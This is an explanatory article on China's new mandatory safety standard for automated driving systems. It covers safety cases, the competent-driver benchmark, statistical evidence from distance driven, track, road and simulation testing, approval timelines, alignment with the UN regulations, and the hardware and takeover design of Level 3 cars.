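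The manufacturer must also disclose which simulation software and models it used, according to 差评. Under the June draft, it must check that its simulations agree with tests of real vehicles. The draft also requires the combined results from simulation, track and road to cover a wide enough range of situations, in enough depth, to support the claims.

Software upgrades are one reason to revise the file. 潘 reports that the company also needs new evidence when the service expands to a new area and when the fleet grows. Rare faults appear more often in a larger fleet, even though each vehicle is no more dangerous than before. If a fault occurs once in 10 million kilometres and each robotaxi drives 200 kilometres a day, a fleet of 100 would have it about every 16 months, and a fleet of 1,000 about every seven weeks.

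### A worked example: a cyclist at a junction

Sun Hang told Tang that the standard fits local traffic better than the UN regulation does because, for example, the Chinese tests include a scenario with electric bicycles. A safety case for a Chinese robotaxi would need to cover electric bicycles. The figures in this example are invented.

A robotaxi is crossing a junction on a dry road. A parked van hides part of the cycle lane, and a woman on an electric bicycle comes out from behind it when the robotaxi is 10 metres from her path. The company claims that, within its operating conditions, the robotaxi does not hit a crossing cyclist whom a competent and attentive driver would have avoided.

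The argument depends mostly on stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. The company says its system reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h the car would need 13.6 metres and would hit the rider, but at 30 km/h it needs 8.3 metres and stops in time. The company argues that the robotaxi recognises when a parked vehicle blocks its view, slows to 30 km/h before the junction, detects the rider as soon as she appears, and brakes fully. It also argues that radar would still detect her if the camera failed.

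The company supports the argument with these results:

| Source | What the company did | Result | Main use in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Ran 40,000 crossings with different rider speeds, light and parked vehicles | Contact in 31, all with the rider first visible less than 8 metres ahead | Covers many combinations, including dangerous ones |
| Track | Ran 120 crossings with a dummy on an electric bicycle, some with the camera switched off | No contact, and stopping points within 0.3 metres of those in simulation | Checks real reaction times and brakes, and the accuracy of the simulator |
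| Road | Recorded 9,000 real crossings by cyclists | No contact, and 14 cases of hard braking | Shows how riders behave and whether the car slows beside parked vehicles |

None of these would be enough alone. The 120 track runs are too few to rule out a failure once in every 50 crossings. The simulation covers far more cases, but its results would be unreliable if the simulated brakes were better than the real ones, so the company needs the track results to check them. The road recordings might show that riders often carry a passenger or come the wrong way down the lane, and the company would then have to add those cases to the simulation.

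Writing out the argument also shows that it may not hold on wet roads. There, the same car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and would then need 11.2 metres to stop from 30 km/h. To fix this, the company has to slow the car to about 25 km/h in rain or exclude rain from the operating conditions.

It also has to explain the 31 simulated collisions. Whether they contradict the claim depends on what a competent and attentive driver would have done.

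### The competent and attentive driver

The full wording of the benchmark refers to a competent and attentive driver who is performing the dynamic driving task. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A system that only matched the average driver's record would not meet the benchmark.

The June draft partly defined "competent". According to 张, the system must be able to anticipate risks, adjust its speed to them and keep a suitable distance from other road users. It must also deal reasonably with areas its sensors cannot fully see, such as the cycle lane behind the van.

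Some narrower requirements do have numerical limits. A commentary by 差评 says that under the June draft, a vehicle changing lanes must not force the one behind to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, measured from one second after the change. It also says that some functions must meet the strictest automotive safety level, which it gives as no more than 10 failures in a billion hours. That figure covers only faults, not misjudgements by a system whose parts all work.

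For overall safety, neither MIIT's statement nor the reports on the drafts give a maximum crash rate, a reaction time for the comparison driver, a minimum distance or a level of statistical confidence. The standard forbids unreasonable risk, not all risk, and even competent drivers sometimes misread what they see. 差评 therefore goes too far in concluding from the mandatory wording that the system must recognise every object correctly within its operating conditions.

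The benchmark may also become harder to meet. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, nine central agencies issued an industry plan in September 2026 that aims to make automated vehicles substantially safer than human drivers. This policy goal is not a condition for type approval, but a company planning a system for 2030 should take it seriously.

A company can apply the benchmark by building a reference driver, a simple simulated person with a set reaction time and braking force. The company then runs the reference driver and its own system through the same situations and compares the results.

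The choice of reference driver can decide whether the robotaxi passes. Suppose the rider at the junction appears only 7 metres ahead, and the robotaxi, travelling at 30 km/h, hits her. A reference driver who arrives at the same speed, takes one second to react and brakes equally hard would hit her at a higher speed, so the robotaxi does better. But a careful driver might have seen the van and slowed to 15 km/h, and would then have stopped in 5.6 metres, a standard the robotaxi fails to meet. The June draft expects the system to anticipate risk, so a reference driver who only reacts seems too weak. The company should include the approach speed in its model and justify it, perhaps with recordings of good drivers at similar junctions.

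A reference driver is useful only in situations somebody has thought to test, so the company also has to argue that its scenarios cover enough of what happens on the road. The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten rider speeds, ten viewing distances, six car speeds, five kinds of light and five road surfaces, a single type of crossing has 15,000 variants.

MIIT says the standard creates a unified set of test scenarios, which makes companies easier to compare. A company's own list should be much longer. Momenta told 潘 that it had drawn more than 100 million kilometres of especially valuable driving from 15 billion kilometres of road data, and uses its simulator to recreate rare events during development. Pony.ai said its simulator generates rare scenes and finds weak points in the system's decisions. Such tools should help a lot, provided the company also shows how often it still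 finds something new. The list is far from complete if every extra million kilometres produces another dangerous situation missing from it.

Most people would understand a comparison of crash rates on real roads. It includes situations that nobody listed, but comparing death rates requires driving an enormous distance.

### How many kilometres would prove it?

If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, the chance that a fleet drives n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate compatible with a record of no fatal crashes at 95% confidence. That rate is 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

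If human driving resulted in one death per 100 million kilometres, a company's system would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Any death during the trial would increase the distance required. The human rate here is a round number for illustration, not an official Chinese figure, and the calculation assumes one death per fatal crash.

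| Deaths in the record | 95% upper bound after 100 million km | Distance needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 100 million km | 300 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 per 100 million km | 470 million km |
| 2 | 6.3 per 100 million km | 630 million km |

Pony.ai announced on 10 August 2026 that its vehicles had driven more than 100 million kilometres autonomously worldwide (Ma, 2026, *Pony.ai’s autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization*). The report doesn't give the number of crashes or deaths. Even with no deaths, the record would be compatible with a death rate three times the illustrative human one. A fleet with twice that human rate would have a 13.5% chance of covering the distance without a death.

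Chi reports that all the test vehicles in China had together covered more than 220 million kilometres, according to figures MIIT released in July. That total is also below 300 million kilometres, and it combines many companies with different systems.

The benchmark also makes the calculation harder. If drunk and distracted drivers caused 40% of deaths while driving only a small share of the distance, the rate for attentive drivers would be about 0.6 deaths per 100 million kilometres. A company would then need to drive 500 million kilometres without a death. It would also need the death rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road, since a company whose robotaxis operate only in cities should not get credit for avoiding crashes on mountain roads.

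A system that is safe enough to pass may also fail this test. A system exactly as safe as the illustrative human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 300 million kilometres without a death. It would have to be more than four times as safe to have a 50% chance. A death therefore does not prove that a system is less safe than a human driver, although the company would have to investigate it.

Software changes weaken the evidence further, because the formula is valid only if the system stays the same. Pony.ai plans to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. If each drove 200 kilometres a day, a fleet of 3,000 would take 500 days, or about 16 months, to cover 300 million kilometres. The company would almost certainly update its software in that time. If it released 20 versions, each would cover an average of 15 million kilometres. With no deaths, the upper bound for a single version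 would be 20 deaths per 100 million kilometres.

Hardware changes cause the same problem. Pony.ai is on its seventh generation of robotaxi and its fourth generation of heavy truck. The kilometres that an earlier robotaxi drove in Guangzhou are weak evidence of how a new 40-tonne truck brakes on a motorway.

Kilometres driven on older software still have some value. If an update changes only how the car displays messages to passengers, most of the driving record should carry over. For a larger change, the company can replay old recordings through the new software and look for cases where its output differs. But a recording can't show how a cyclist would have responded if the car had braked earlier, so the company needs a simulation for such cases.

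Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. If attentive drivers had one injury crash per 2 million kilometres, again an illustrative figure, a company could show that its system was no worse after about 6 million kilometres without an injury crash. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis could drive that far in ten days. The company would still have to argue that fewer minor injuries mean fewer deaths, which is not always true, because a system could avoid nearly every low-speed collision and still fail to detect a stationary lorry at 100 km/h.

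Momenta's representative told 潘 that large-scale Level 4 service needs at least 100 billion kilometres of driving data, but that this data alone isn't sufficient. That is more than 300 times the distance calculated above, but a developer needs data to find and learn from rare events as well as to estimate a death rate. Much of the data presumably comes from customers' cars with a person at the wheel, so Momenta can use it to learn what happens on the road but not to measure how often the system would crash without that person.

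### Is the benchmark too vague?

Two companies could test the same car against different reference drivers and reach opposite conclusions, as the junction example shows. Sidley's criticism of undefined words in the February draft applies here too. If MIIT has not said how good a competent driver is, neither the manufacturer nor the family of someone its car has injured can be sure what the manufacturer has to prove.

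Companies write their own safety cases, which adds to the problem. A team that has spent four years on a system wants it to be safe and wants to sell it. Even an honest team may look for tests that support its claims and stop once it has enough. It might also describe the 31 simulated collisions as unavoidable without asking whether the car should have been going more slowly.

As with the 2024 standard, the main drafting bodies included many companies that have to comply, among them 18 vehicle makers, according to Chi. Their knowledge was probably indispensable, but they had an obvious interest in a benchmark that gave them leeway.

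Fixed numbers would also have drawbacks. If MIIT required 300 million kilometres without a death, a company could drive most of them on quiet motorways in good weather. A maximum crash rate per kilometre would give robotaxi operators a reason to avoid the streets around schools and hospitals. If every test used the same dummy crossing at the same speed, engineers could tune the car to that test and learn little about how it responds to real cyclists. A safety case at least requires the company to explain why its roads and scenarios are representative.

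The standard uses numbers to assess narrow behaviour, such as cutting in front of another car, and arguments to assess overall safety, which seems right. But it leaves too much of the comparison with a human driver to the manufacturer. MIIT could partly fix this without setting a crash rate if it published a few reference drivers for common situations and required companies to justify any departure from them. It could also require a public summary of each safety case. The ministry did not mention publication in its August statement.

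A company can deal with some of the bias itself. It should write down its reference driver, list of scenarios and statistical targets before the main tests begin, and keep a dated copy. It should then pay somebody outside the project to look for flaws in the argument. In the cyclist example, that person should ask why the robotaxi was doing 30 km/h past a parked van.

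## Passing the inspection and the tests

Inspectors first review the company and then its safety case. A third-party body tests the vehicle "on this basis", according to MIIT's account in 人民日报海外版's *自动驾驶有了统一“准入门槛”* (2026). Good test drives are therefore unlikely to make up for a weak safety case.

### Reviewing the company and its file

The company review covers the safety management system and whether the manufacturer has the means to test its own product. An inspector could ask to see the simulator, the measuring equipment and the track bookings as well as the procedures. MIIT's wording does not clearly require a carmaker to own a proving ground, so a small truck maker that hires one should ask whether a contract is enough.

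Inspectors then check the safety case for completeness and robustness, but MIIT's account doesn't define either term. A safety case is incomplete if, for example, the car can drive itself at night but the file contains no night tests.

Robustness presumably means that the argument still holds when one of its assumptions is slightly wrong. The robotaxi in the cyclist example had 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and needed 8.3 metres with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the inspector assumes 0.5 seconds, the stopping distance rises to 9.95 metres and the robotaxi barely stops in time. At 0.6 seconds, it hits the rider. The company should find out where its argument fails before the inspector does.

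### The track test

GB/T 41798-2022 covers tests on a closed track. *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard from the point of view of a Beijing vehicle-testing institute. The paper's counts for the six main groups add up to 30 tests.

| Group | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and signals | 6 | Speed limits, traffic lights, lane signals on expressways |
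| Road layout and obstacles | 9 | Tunnels, roundabouts, toll stations, roadworks |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 3 | A person on a crossing, a bicycle in the same lane |
| Nearby vehicles | 5 | A car cutting in, an oncoming car using the test vehicle's lane |
| Emergency avoidance | 4 | A pedestrian stepping out, a stationary car revealed when the one ahead swerves away |
| Stopping | 3 | A set stopping point, a bus stop |

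Further tests cover handing control to a person and minimal risk manoeuvres. A vehicle takes only the tests that match where it is meant to drive, so a Level 3 system for motorways could skip the tests involving bus stops.

The vehicle performs each test three times and must pass every time. It fails if it crosses a solid lane line, doesn't keep to the speed set for that stretch, doesn't follow the lane arrows, misuses its lights or hits road infrastructure.

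The three-run rule is much better at catching a generally unreliable system than one with a single weak spot. If all 30 tests apply and a vehicle has a 1% chance of failing any one run, it has only a 40% chance of passing all 90. But a car that fails one toll-station run in ten would still pass the toll-station test 73% of the time.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the standard. It specifies concrete or asphalt with good grip and has no requirements for wet, snowy, gravel or mud surfaces. The test targets include ordinary cars, bicycles and motorcycles, but not the cattle and sheep found on country roads. The test records need not include the distance between the vehicle and a pedestrian, which seems a serious omission because a car that stops two centimetres from a person can get the same result as one that stops two metres away. GB 44721 adds its own unified set of scenarios,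 including the one with electric bicycles, and may close some of these gaps.

### The road test

The public-road test puts the vehicle in traffic that is not staged. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 44719-2024* (2024) sets a minimum of 72 hours in total, spread over several continuous drives, with further conditions on how the hours are made up. Only time with the automated driving function switched on counts, and testers record each type of road separately. Driving for 72 hours covers 5,760 kilometres at an average of 80 km/h, or 1,800 kilometres in a city at 25 km/h.

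Collecting those hours could take 18 days for a system that works only in slow motorway traffic, if conditions are suitable for four hours a day. If the function works in light below 50 lux, the vehicle also needs night tests. Most street lighting is dimmer than that, so nearly any system that works after dark will need them.

To pass, the vehicle must not cause an accident for which it is responsible. The safety driver must never have to step in, except for reasons such as a change of destination. The vehicle also has to:

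- keep within the speed limit and obey lights, signs and markings
- stop with its whole body behind the stop line
- stay off lane lines except when changing lanes
- give way to pedestrians and cyclists on crossings
- keep out of the emergency lane unless there is an emergency.

Testers also judge the drive as a whole. The vehicle should not wait too long, hold up other traffic or brake hard for no reason. Testers could disagree about how long is too long at a busy junction, so the company should keep its own recording of any stop that might seem too long.

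The required equipment makes it harder to dispute what happened. It records the vehicle's movement at least 50 times a second, or at least once every 44 centimetres at 80 km/h. Cameras film the surrounding traffic, the safety driver's face, the steering wheel and the pedals.

A 72-hour test provides very little statistical evidence. A system that needed a human to step in once every 72 hours on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without an intervention. By the rule of three, a test with no interventions shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 24 hours of use. For someone who uses the system for an hour a day, that could still mean one every three or four weeks. The company therefore needs its safety case to show that the system is good enough, although the road test can catch a poor one.

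The software and hardware of the driving function must stay the same throughout the test. A company that finds and fixes a fault after 50 hours will therefore probably have to start again.

The rules may also change between a carmaker's tests and its application. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a first amendment to GB/T 44719, which is out for public consultation, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027. A carmaker that tests in spring and applies in July should ask the testing body now which version will count.

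### Is simulation optional?

GB/T 47025-2026, the simulation standard, took effect on 28 January 2026. It covers the test procedure and the credibility of the simulator. The public summaries give no minimum number of simulated runs or pass mark.

On 5 August state television reported that simulation was "optional" but that a vehicle could not skip the track test, the road test or the third-party inspection. The report, CCTV Finance's *智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全国标发布！核心要点梳理* (2026), presents all of these as one sequence, without separating the tests a manufacturer does during development from those a third party does afterwards.

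For development, "optional" is wrong. MIIT's announcement requires the manufacturer to carry out simulation, track and road tests.

MIIT says that in the confirmatory stage the third-party body combines "methods such as" track, road and simulation tests. MIIT does not describe simulation as optional, but its wording leaves unclear whether every vehicle must undergo all three. State television may have been describing a choice that the full text gives to the testing body. The October draft on automated parking provides for both physical and simulated confirmatory tests, which suggests that MIIT sees simulation as a normal part of this stage. A company should plan for third-party simulation unless the official text's clause on confirmatory tests rules it out for its vehicle.

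### Checking a simulator against real driving

The basic method is to run the same situation on a track and in the simulator, then compare the two. *Confidence Evaluation Method for Autonomous Driving Simulation Testing* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at the carmaker Changan. The researchers ran six tests for each of four types of scenario, covering braking, acceleration and steering. They then checked whether the simulated car acted at the same moments as the real one, and whether its controls followed the same pattern.

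For timing they used relative error, which stayed below 5%. If the real car began to brake 2 seconds after another car cut in, the simulated car would have to begin between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. For the pattern they used the Pearson correlation coefficient. With real readings x and simulated readings y, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the two curves rise and fall exactly together. The Changan team's values were all above 0.95.

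A simulation can correlate closely with real tests and still be dangerously wrong. If the simulated brakes were always 20% stronger than the real ones, the correlation would still be exactly 1. But a real car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 49 metres to stop from 80 km/h once the brakes are on, while the simulated car, braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 41. A company should therefore also compare stopping distances and smallest gaps. The 0.95 and 5% are one carmaker's results, and nothing published sets them as the threshold for approval.

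A testing body will also want to know how the company looks after its simulator. *Simulation Credibility Assessment System for Type Approval of Autonomous Driving Products* (Zhang, Lü and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-part check: management, analysis, verification and validation. In their usual engineering sense, these terms cover who controls the versions, what the simulator leaves out, whether its code does what the designers intended, and whether its results match reality. Three of the five researchers work at a Shanghai vehicle-testing centre, so some testing bodies are preparing for this work.

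### Testing bodies, capacity and cost

MIIT's announcement does not name the third-party bodies. The Shanghai centre and the Beijing institute are plausible candidates. So is the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, which helped draft the simulation standard, according to MPR China Certification's *China Releases GB/T 47025-2026 for Automated Driving Simulation Testing* (2026). Before paying a deposit to any of these bodies, a company should get written confirmation that MIIT will accept its reports.

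In 2024 China had more than 10 national test sites and more than 40 local ones, mostly in the east, according to Feng and colleagues. Probably fewer can carry out approval tests, because having a track does not entitle a site to do so.

MIIT has not announced fees or a standard time per model, but the test standards allow a rough estimate of the time. If each of 90 track runs takes 20 minutes including the reset, the track work takes 30 hours, or five six-hour days. At six active hours a day, the road test takes another 12 days. One crew would need 17 working days per model and could test about 14 models a year. A body with five crews could test about 70. This estimate leaves out bad weather, repeat tests and simulation.

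Given those figures, a long queue for Level 3 and Level 4 road tests looks unlikely, since only two Level 3 models received permits in 2025. The Level 2 standard could still cause delays, because it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to far more cars, which may need the same tracks and engineers. A shortage of people who can judge a safety case or a simulator could cause delays too, as they are probably scarcer than tracks. Some waiting seems likely in spring 2027, perhaps with a second peak in the months before July or August 2028, when already approved models have to comply.

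### Counting back from 1 July 2027

Suppose a carmaker wants to apply on the first day and needs all its reports by then. The durations below are planning assumptions, not official times.

| Date | What has to be ready | Time allowed for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2027 | Company records, for the review of the safety management system | Six weeks, including the Lunar New Year holiday |
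| 2 March | Complete safety case, with the software frozen | Six weeks for inspection and questions |
| 13 April | Test vehicles and simulator | Seven weeks for tests, including some repeats |
| 1 June | Test reports | One month to correct the file and prepare the application |
| 1 July | Application | |

So the company has to complete the file by early March, or by early January if it allows two months for a queue. A carmaker that has not started its safety case by December 2026 will almost certainly miss both dates.

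A company that misses these dates can still submit a new model in September or November, though the model will launch later. That is better than freezing unfinished software in March to meet the schedule, failing in May and repeating the 72 hours. The timetable doesn't include the separate traffic-rules test that the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would introduce.

### The two UN regulations

The UN adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 in June 2026. It shares a guidance document with its companion, UN Regulation No. 185, but the two have different legal effects.

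Global technical regulations come under a 1998 agreement whose members include China, the United States and the European Union. Members write the rules into their own law but do not have to accept each other's approvals. UN Regulations come under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, the UK and Japan but not China. Countries that apply a UN Regulation accept type approvals granted under it by other countries that apply it.

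A carmaker therefore cannot use a Chinese approval to sell the model in Germany, or an approval under Regulation No. 185 to sell it in China. A Chinese company can still apply to a European authority for approval under No. 185, using much of the evidence it prepared at home.

The Chinese standard overlaps heavily with the UN text, which covers safety management, the safety case, testing over the product's life and safety after deployment, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026). China Daily's *automated driving global code greenlit* traces the Chinese test scenarios to the same international "multipillar" approach, which combines several kinds of test and audit. Wu's *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that China was vice-chair of the working party responsible for the UN text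 and co-chair of the group on functional requirements.

According to MIIT, China adds more detailed requirements for each level of automation, fuller rules on informing and training users, and unified test scenarios. Carmakers should compare the Chinese and international texts clause by clause, because the ministry led the work on the standard and has an interest in presenting it as both internationally aligned and better suited to China.

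### Using the same evidence abroad

How much a company can reuse depends on whether the evidence is about the vehicle or about the place where it drives.

| Evidence from China | Likely use in a foreign application |
|---|---|
| Safety management records | Most of them, with added procedures for foreign customers and incident reports |
| Analysis of faults | Nearly all of it, if the hardware is the same |
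| Analysis of traffic hazards | Part of it, after a review of local roads and behaviour |
| Simulator validation | Most of it for the same vehicle, with new local scenarios |
| Track results | Useful support, though the authority may want to witness some tests again |
| 72-hour road test | Very little, because signs, rules and drivers differ |

Doing this work for their home market also helps Chinese exporters abroad. The European Union's existing rules on fully automated vehicles also require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, and a company with a sound Chinese safety case will already have done most of the engineering behind them. It would help to write one core file about the vehicle and a separate part for each country, in a form that foreign inspectors can follow. A carmaker that tunes its system only to pass the Chinese scenarios will have a harder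 time in Japan or Britain, where traffic drives on the left.

Exporters can also expect the UN rules to change. In November 2026, China joined six other parties in asking for a mandate to amend both regulations. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they want intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. A revision of the shared guidance, also circulated in November 2026, would clarify that a system driving in "real time" may combine map data with its sensor readings. That interpretation would not be binding, but it would help companies whose systems rely on detailed maps.

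SESEC expects the shared core to make compliance less complex for European companies, but warns that China's local requirements and short timetable may raise their costs and delay their launches. Some already know the Chinese rules well, since Mercedes-Benz's and BMW's Chinese companies helped draft the simulation standard.

The Chinese standard also draws on UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane. A German carmaker with a motorway system approved under No. 157 could probably reuse its brake tests and much of its analysis of sensor faults. It would still have to show how the car handles Chinese toll stations and the lane signals on expressways, and test it on Chinese roads for at least 72 hours.

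The 72 hours are likely to be a small part of the work. The carmaker may need months of local driving data to find out where its software misreads Chinese traffic, then more time to fix and retest it. If its engineers are in Stuttgart, it must also check which recordings may leave China, especially since new standards on location and mapping data are due to take effect on 1 October 2027.

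## What carmakers must change in Level 3 cars

A carmaker can avoid writing a safety case by keeping its cars at Level 2. Those cars will still have to meet GB 47955-2026, the mandatory standard for driver assistance, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Staying at Level 2 or moving to Level 3

Carmakers also have more work to do on Level 2 cars under GB 47955-2026. The standard covers basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). A single-lane system keeps the car in its lane, while a navigation-assisted one follows a planned route. The standard also has rules on data recording, the manufacturer's safety arrangements, controls and displays, and user instruction and training.

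The authorities had reason to regulate these systems. More than half of China's new energy vehicles had them by September 2025, according to *组合驾驶辅助：标尺已定 安全有道* (马, 2025). The same function could perform differently in two models of one brand, and a widely publicised crash that year had damaged public trust.

A carmaker that sells a Level 3 car can let the driver stop watching the road. In return, it needs the safety case, third-party tests and extra equipment described below, and it takes on more of the legal risk after a crash.

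Level 3 may also seem worse than Level 2 at first. A Level 2 system might change lanes and take exits on motorways nationwide, while the Level 3 system in the same car works only on certain roads below 80 km/h. 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026) reports that Li Bin, the founder of the carmaker NIO, said in October 2026 that one measure of automated driving would be whether customers pay for it. Few people will pay much for a system that lets them read email on only a few stretches of road. A carmaker whose customers mostly drive in town would probably do better to improve its Level 2 system first.

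A company that offers both levels in one car has to make sure that the driver always knows which one is active.

### Switching the system on

Under the June draft, a Level 3 system must detect whether it is within its operating conditions, 刘 reports. When a driver joins a motorway and presses the Level 3 button, for example, the car might check the road, its speed, the rain, the driver's seat belt and its own sensors.

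If one of these checks fails, the button should have no effect. A warning in the manual against using the system in heavy rain isn't enough. The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would require manufacturers to make the system impossible to activate outside its operating conditions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The draft law would also forbid unauthorised changes to the automated driving function, so carmakers should protect it against owners who install altered software.

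Once the system is on, it does all the driving, and the display must make that obvious. It is dangerous for a driver to believe that Level 3 is active when the car is at Level 2, because then nobody is watching the road. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres if the driver looks down for five seconds.

To prevent this, the carmaker could use a different colour around the whole display, a distinct sound at each change and a spoken message, which would work better than a slightly different icon. It should test these signals on ordinary drivers by asking them at random moments whether they may look away. The trial needs more than 50 people, because even if all 50 answer correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 6% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence).

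### Checking that the driver can take over

A Level 2 driver-monitoring camera needs new software to do the monitoring that Level 3 requires. Its existing software detects when the driver looks away from the road, which is normal at Level 3. The new software must determine whether a driver who is watching a film, for example, could stop and take over driving.

UN Regulation No. 157, the older lane-keeping rule on which the Chinese standard draws, shows one way to check that the driver is available. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have each shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. The car then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request. It issues the request without that delay if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles the belt.

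Sunglasses, a face mask or a dark cabin can hide these signs. If the monitor is too sensitive, it will keep warning drivers who are awake until they look for ways to defeat it. If it isn't sensitive enough, it may not detect that a driver is asleep until the car needs him to take over. The carmaker should measure both errors with drivers of different heights and ages, by day and at night.

### The takeover request

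The public summaries of the Chinese standard give no minimum time for a takeover. Until they have checked the official text, carmakers can reasonably use the figures in Regulation No. 157 for planning. Under that rule, the takeover request must escalate within 4 seconds, and a minimal risk manoeuvre may normally start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. The table shows how far a car would travel if nobody responded and it then braked gently, at 4 metres per second squared.

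| Moment | Distance at 80 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request begins | 0 m | 0 m |
| Stronger warning, after 4 seconds | 89 m | 133 m |
| Braking begins, after 10 seconds | 222 m | 333 m |
| Car stops | 284 m | 472 m |

A ten-second warning gives the driver enough time to take over for events the system can predict, such as the end of the motorway or roadworks marked on its map. The system can't give that much warning if a mattress falls off a van 100 metres ahead, so it has to respond without the driver's help. It must also keep controlling the car after requesting a takeover.

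Ten seconds' notice may also be short for someone absorbed in a film. Most people can grab a steering wheel in two or three seconds, but they may need longer to understand the traffic around them. Carmakers should probably give more notice of anything they can predict.

### If nobody responds

If the driver doesn't take over, the car has to begin its minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end clear of traffic. For example, if the driver has fainted in the fast lane of a three-lane motorway, the car has to switch on its hazard lights, slow down, cross two lanes and stop on the hard shoulder. According to reports of the June draft, it may not force a car behind it to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, counting from one second after the lane change.

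That limit determines how far behind the car its sensors must reach. If the car has slowed to 60 km/h and another is approaching at 120 km/h in the target lane, the gap closes at 16.7 metres per second. The other car closes 17 metres in the first second and another 46 metres while braking at the limit, so the gap must be at least 63 metres when the lane change ends. If changing lanes takes three seconds, the sensors need to detect the other car at about 113 metres. Slowing down less before changing lanes would reduce this distance.

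A car may be unable to pull over in a tunnel or on a long bridge without a hard shoulder, or in traffic too dense to leave a gap. Sun Hang described stopping at the roadside as an aim of the approved text, which suggests some allowance for these situations, but carmakers should check the exact wording. They could also exclude the worst stretches of road from the system's operating conditions, though the system would then keep switching off.

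### Handing back control

The system also has to recognise when the driver means to take over. A knee brushing the steering wheel at 100 km/h should not end automated driving, but the steering motor must not resist a driver who turns the wheel hard to avoid something. A sensible design would wait until the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road before an ordinary handover, but give way immediately to a strong, deliberate movement.

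Carmakers also need to plan carefully what the car does when Level 3 ends. If it switches automatically to Level 2, it keeps steering and the driver may not notice the change. Switching straight to manual driving makes the change obvious but leaves a driver who reacts slowly without assistance. It is probably safer to keep the assistance on for a few seconds, sound a clear signal, and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver's hands leave the wheel again.

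### Extra requirements for motorways and expressways

Unlike the 2024 standard, the new standard has separate technical requirements for Level 3 functions on motorways and urban expressways, according to 葛 and 肖. They give no figures for these requirements, so carmakers must take the speeds, distances and times from the official text and should not treat the calculations here as limits.

At higher speeds, the system must recognise obstacles from farther away. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 71 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 152 metres from 120 km/h. A system that reliably recognises a stationary car at 100 metres could therefore stop in time from 80 km/h, but not from 120 km/h unless it brakes much harder, which might not be possible on a wet road.

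Motorways are the obvious place to start with Level 3 driving because they normally have no traffic lights or pedestrians. Ji Xuehong, the researcher at North China University of Technology, told 葛 and 肖 that some carmakers may sell Level 3 systems for motorway use first.

### Backup brakes, steering and power

If the electric brake booster fails in a Level 2 car, the driver is already watching the road and can push the pedal harder. A Level 3 driver may not touch the pedal for ten seconds or more, so the car needs another way to brake in the meantime.

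The same reasoning applies to steering. Many carmakers will want a steering motor with two sets of windings and separate electronics, so that the car can still reach the hard shoulder after one fault. This is an engineering conclusion. According to reports, the standard sets out what the system must achieve and lets manufacturers choose the parts.

The backup power supply has to last for the whole manoeuvre. If the car waits 10 seconds for the driver to respond and then covers 500 metres to a lay-by at 40 km/h, it needs 55 seconds of power for the steering, brakes, sensors and computer. The hazard lights have to work for much longer.

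A second computer can be less powerful than the main one if it only has to stop the car safely. But it still needs a view of the lanes to the side and behind. If all the cameras send their pictures through the main computer, the second one will get none when the main one fails.

The driver-facing camera usually costs much less than these changes, though it needs infrared light to work at night. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, said that backup systems, more powerful chips and safety cases would all raise carmakers' costs, but that larger volumes should lower the cost per car over time.

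Owners also can't expect Level 3 to arrive overnight as a software update, because an update can't add hardware such as a second brake circuit. In December 2025, the newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported that carmakers had ruled out directly upgrading Level 2 cars for the time being.

### The false claim about lidar

*Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (Ian, 2026) found that the draft does not prescribe sensors. Claims that spread online in June 2026 were false, including that Level 3 cars would need both cameras and millimetre-wave radar, that Level 4 vehicles would also need lidar (laser ranging), and that camera-only systems would be illegal.

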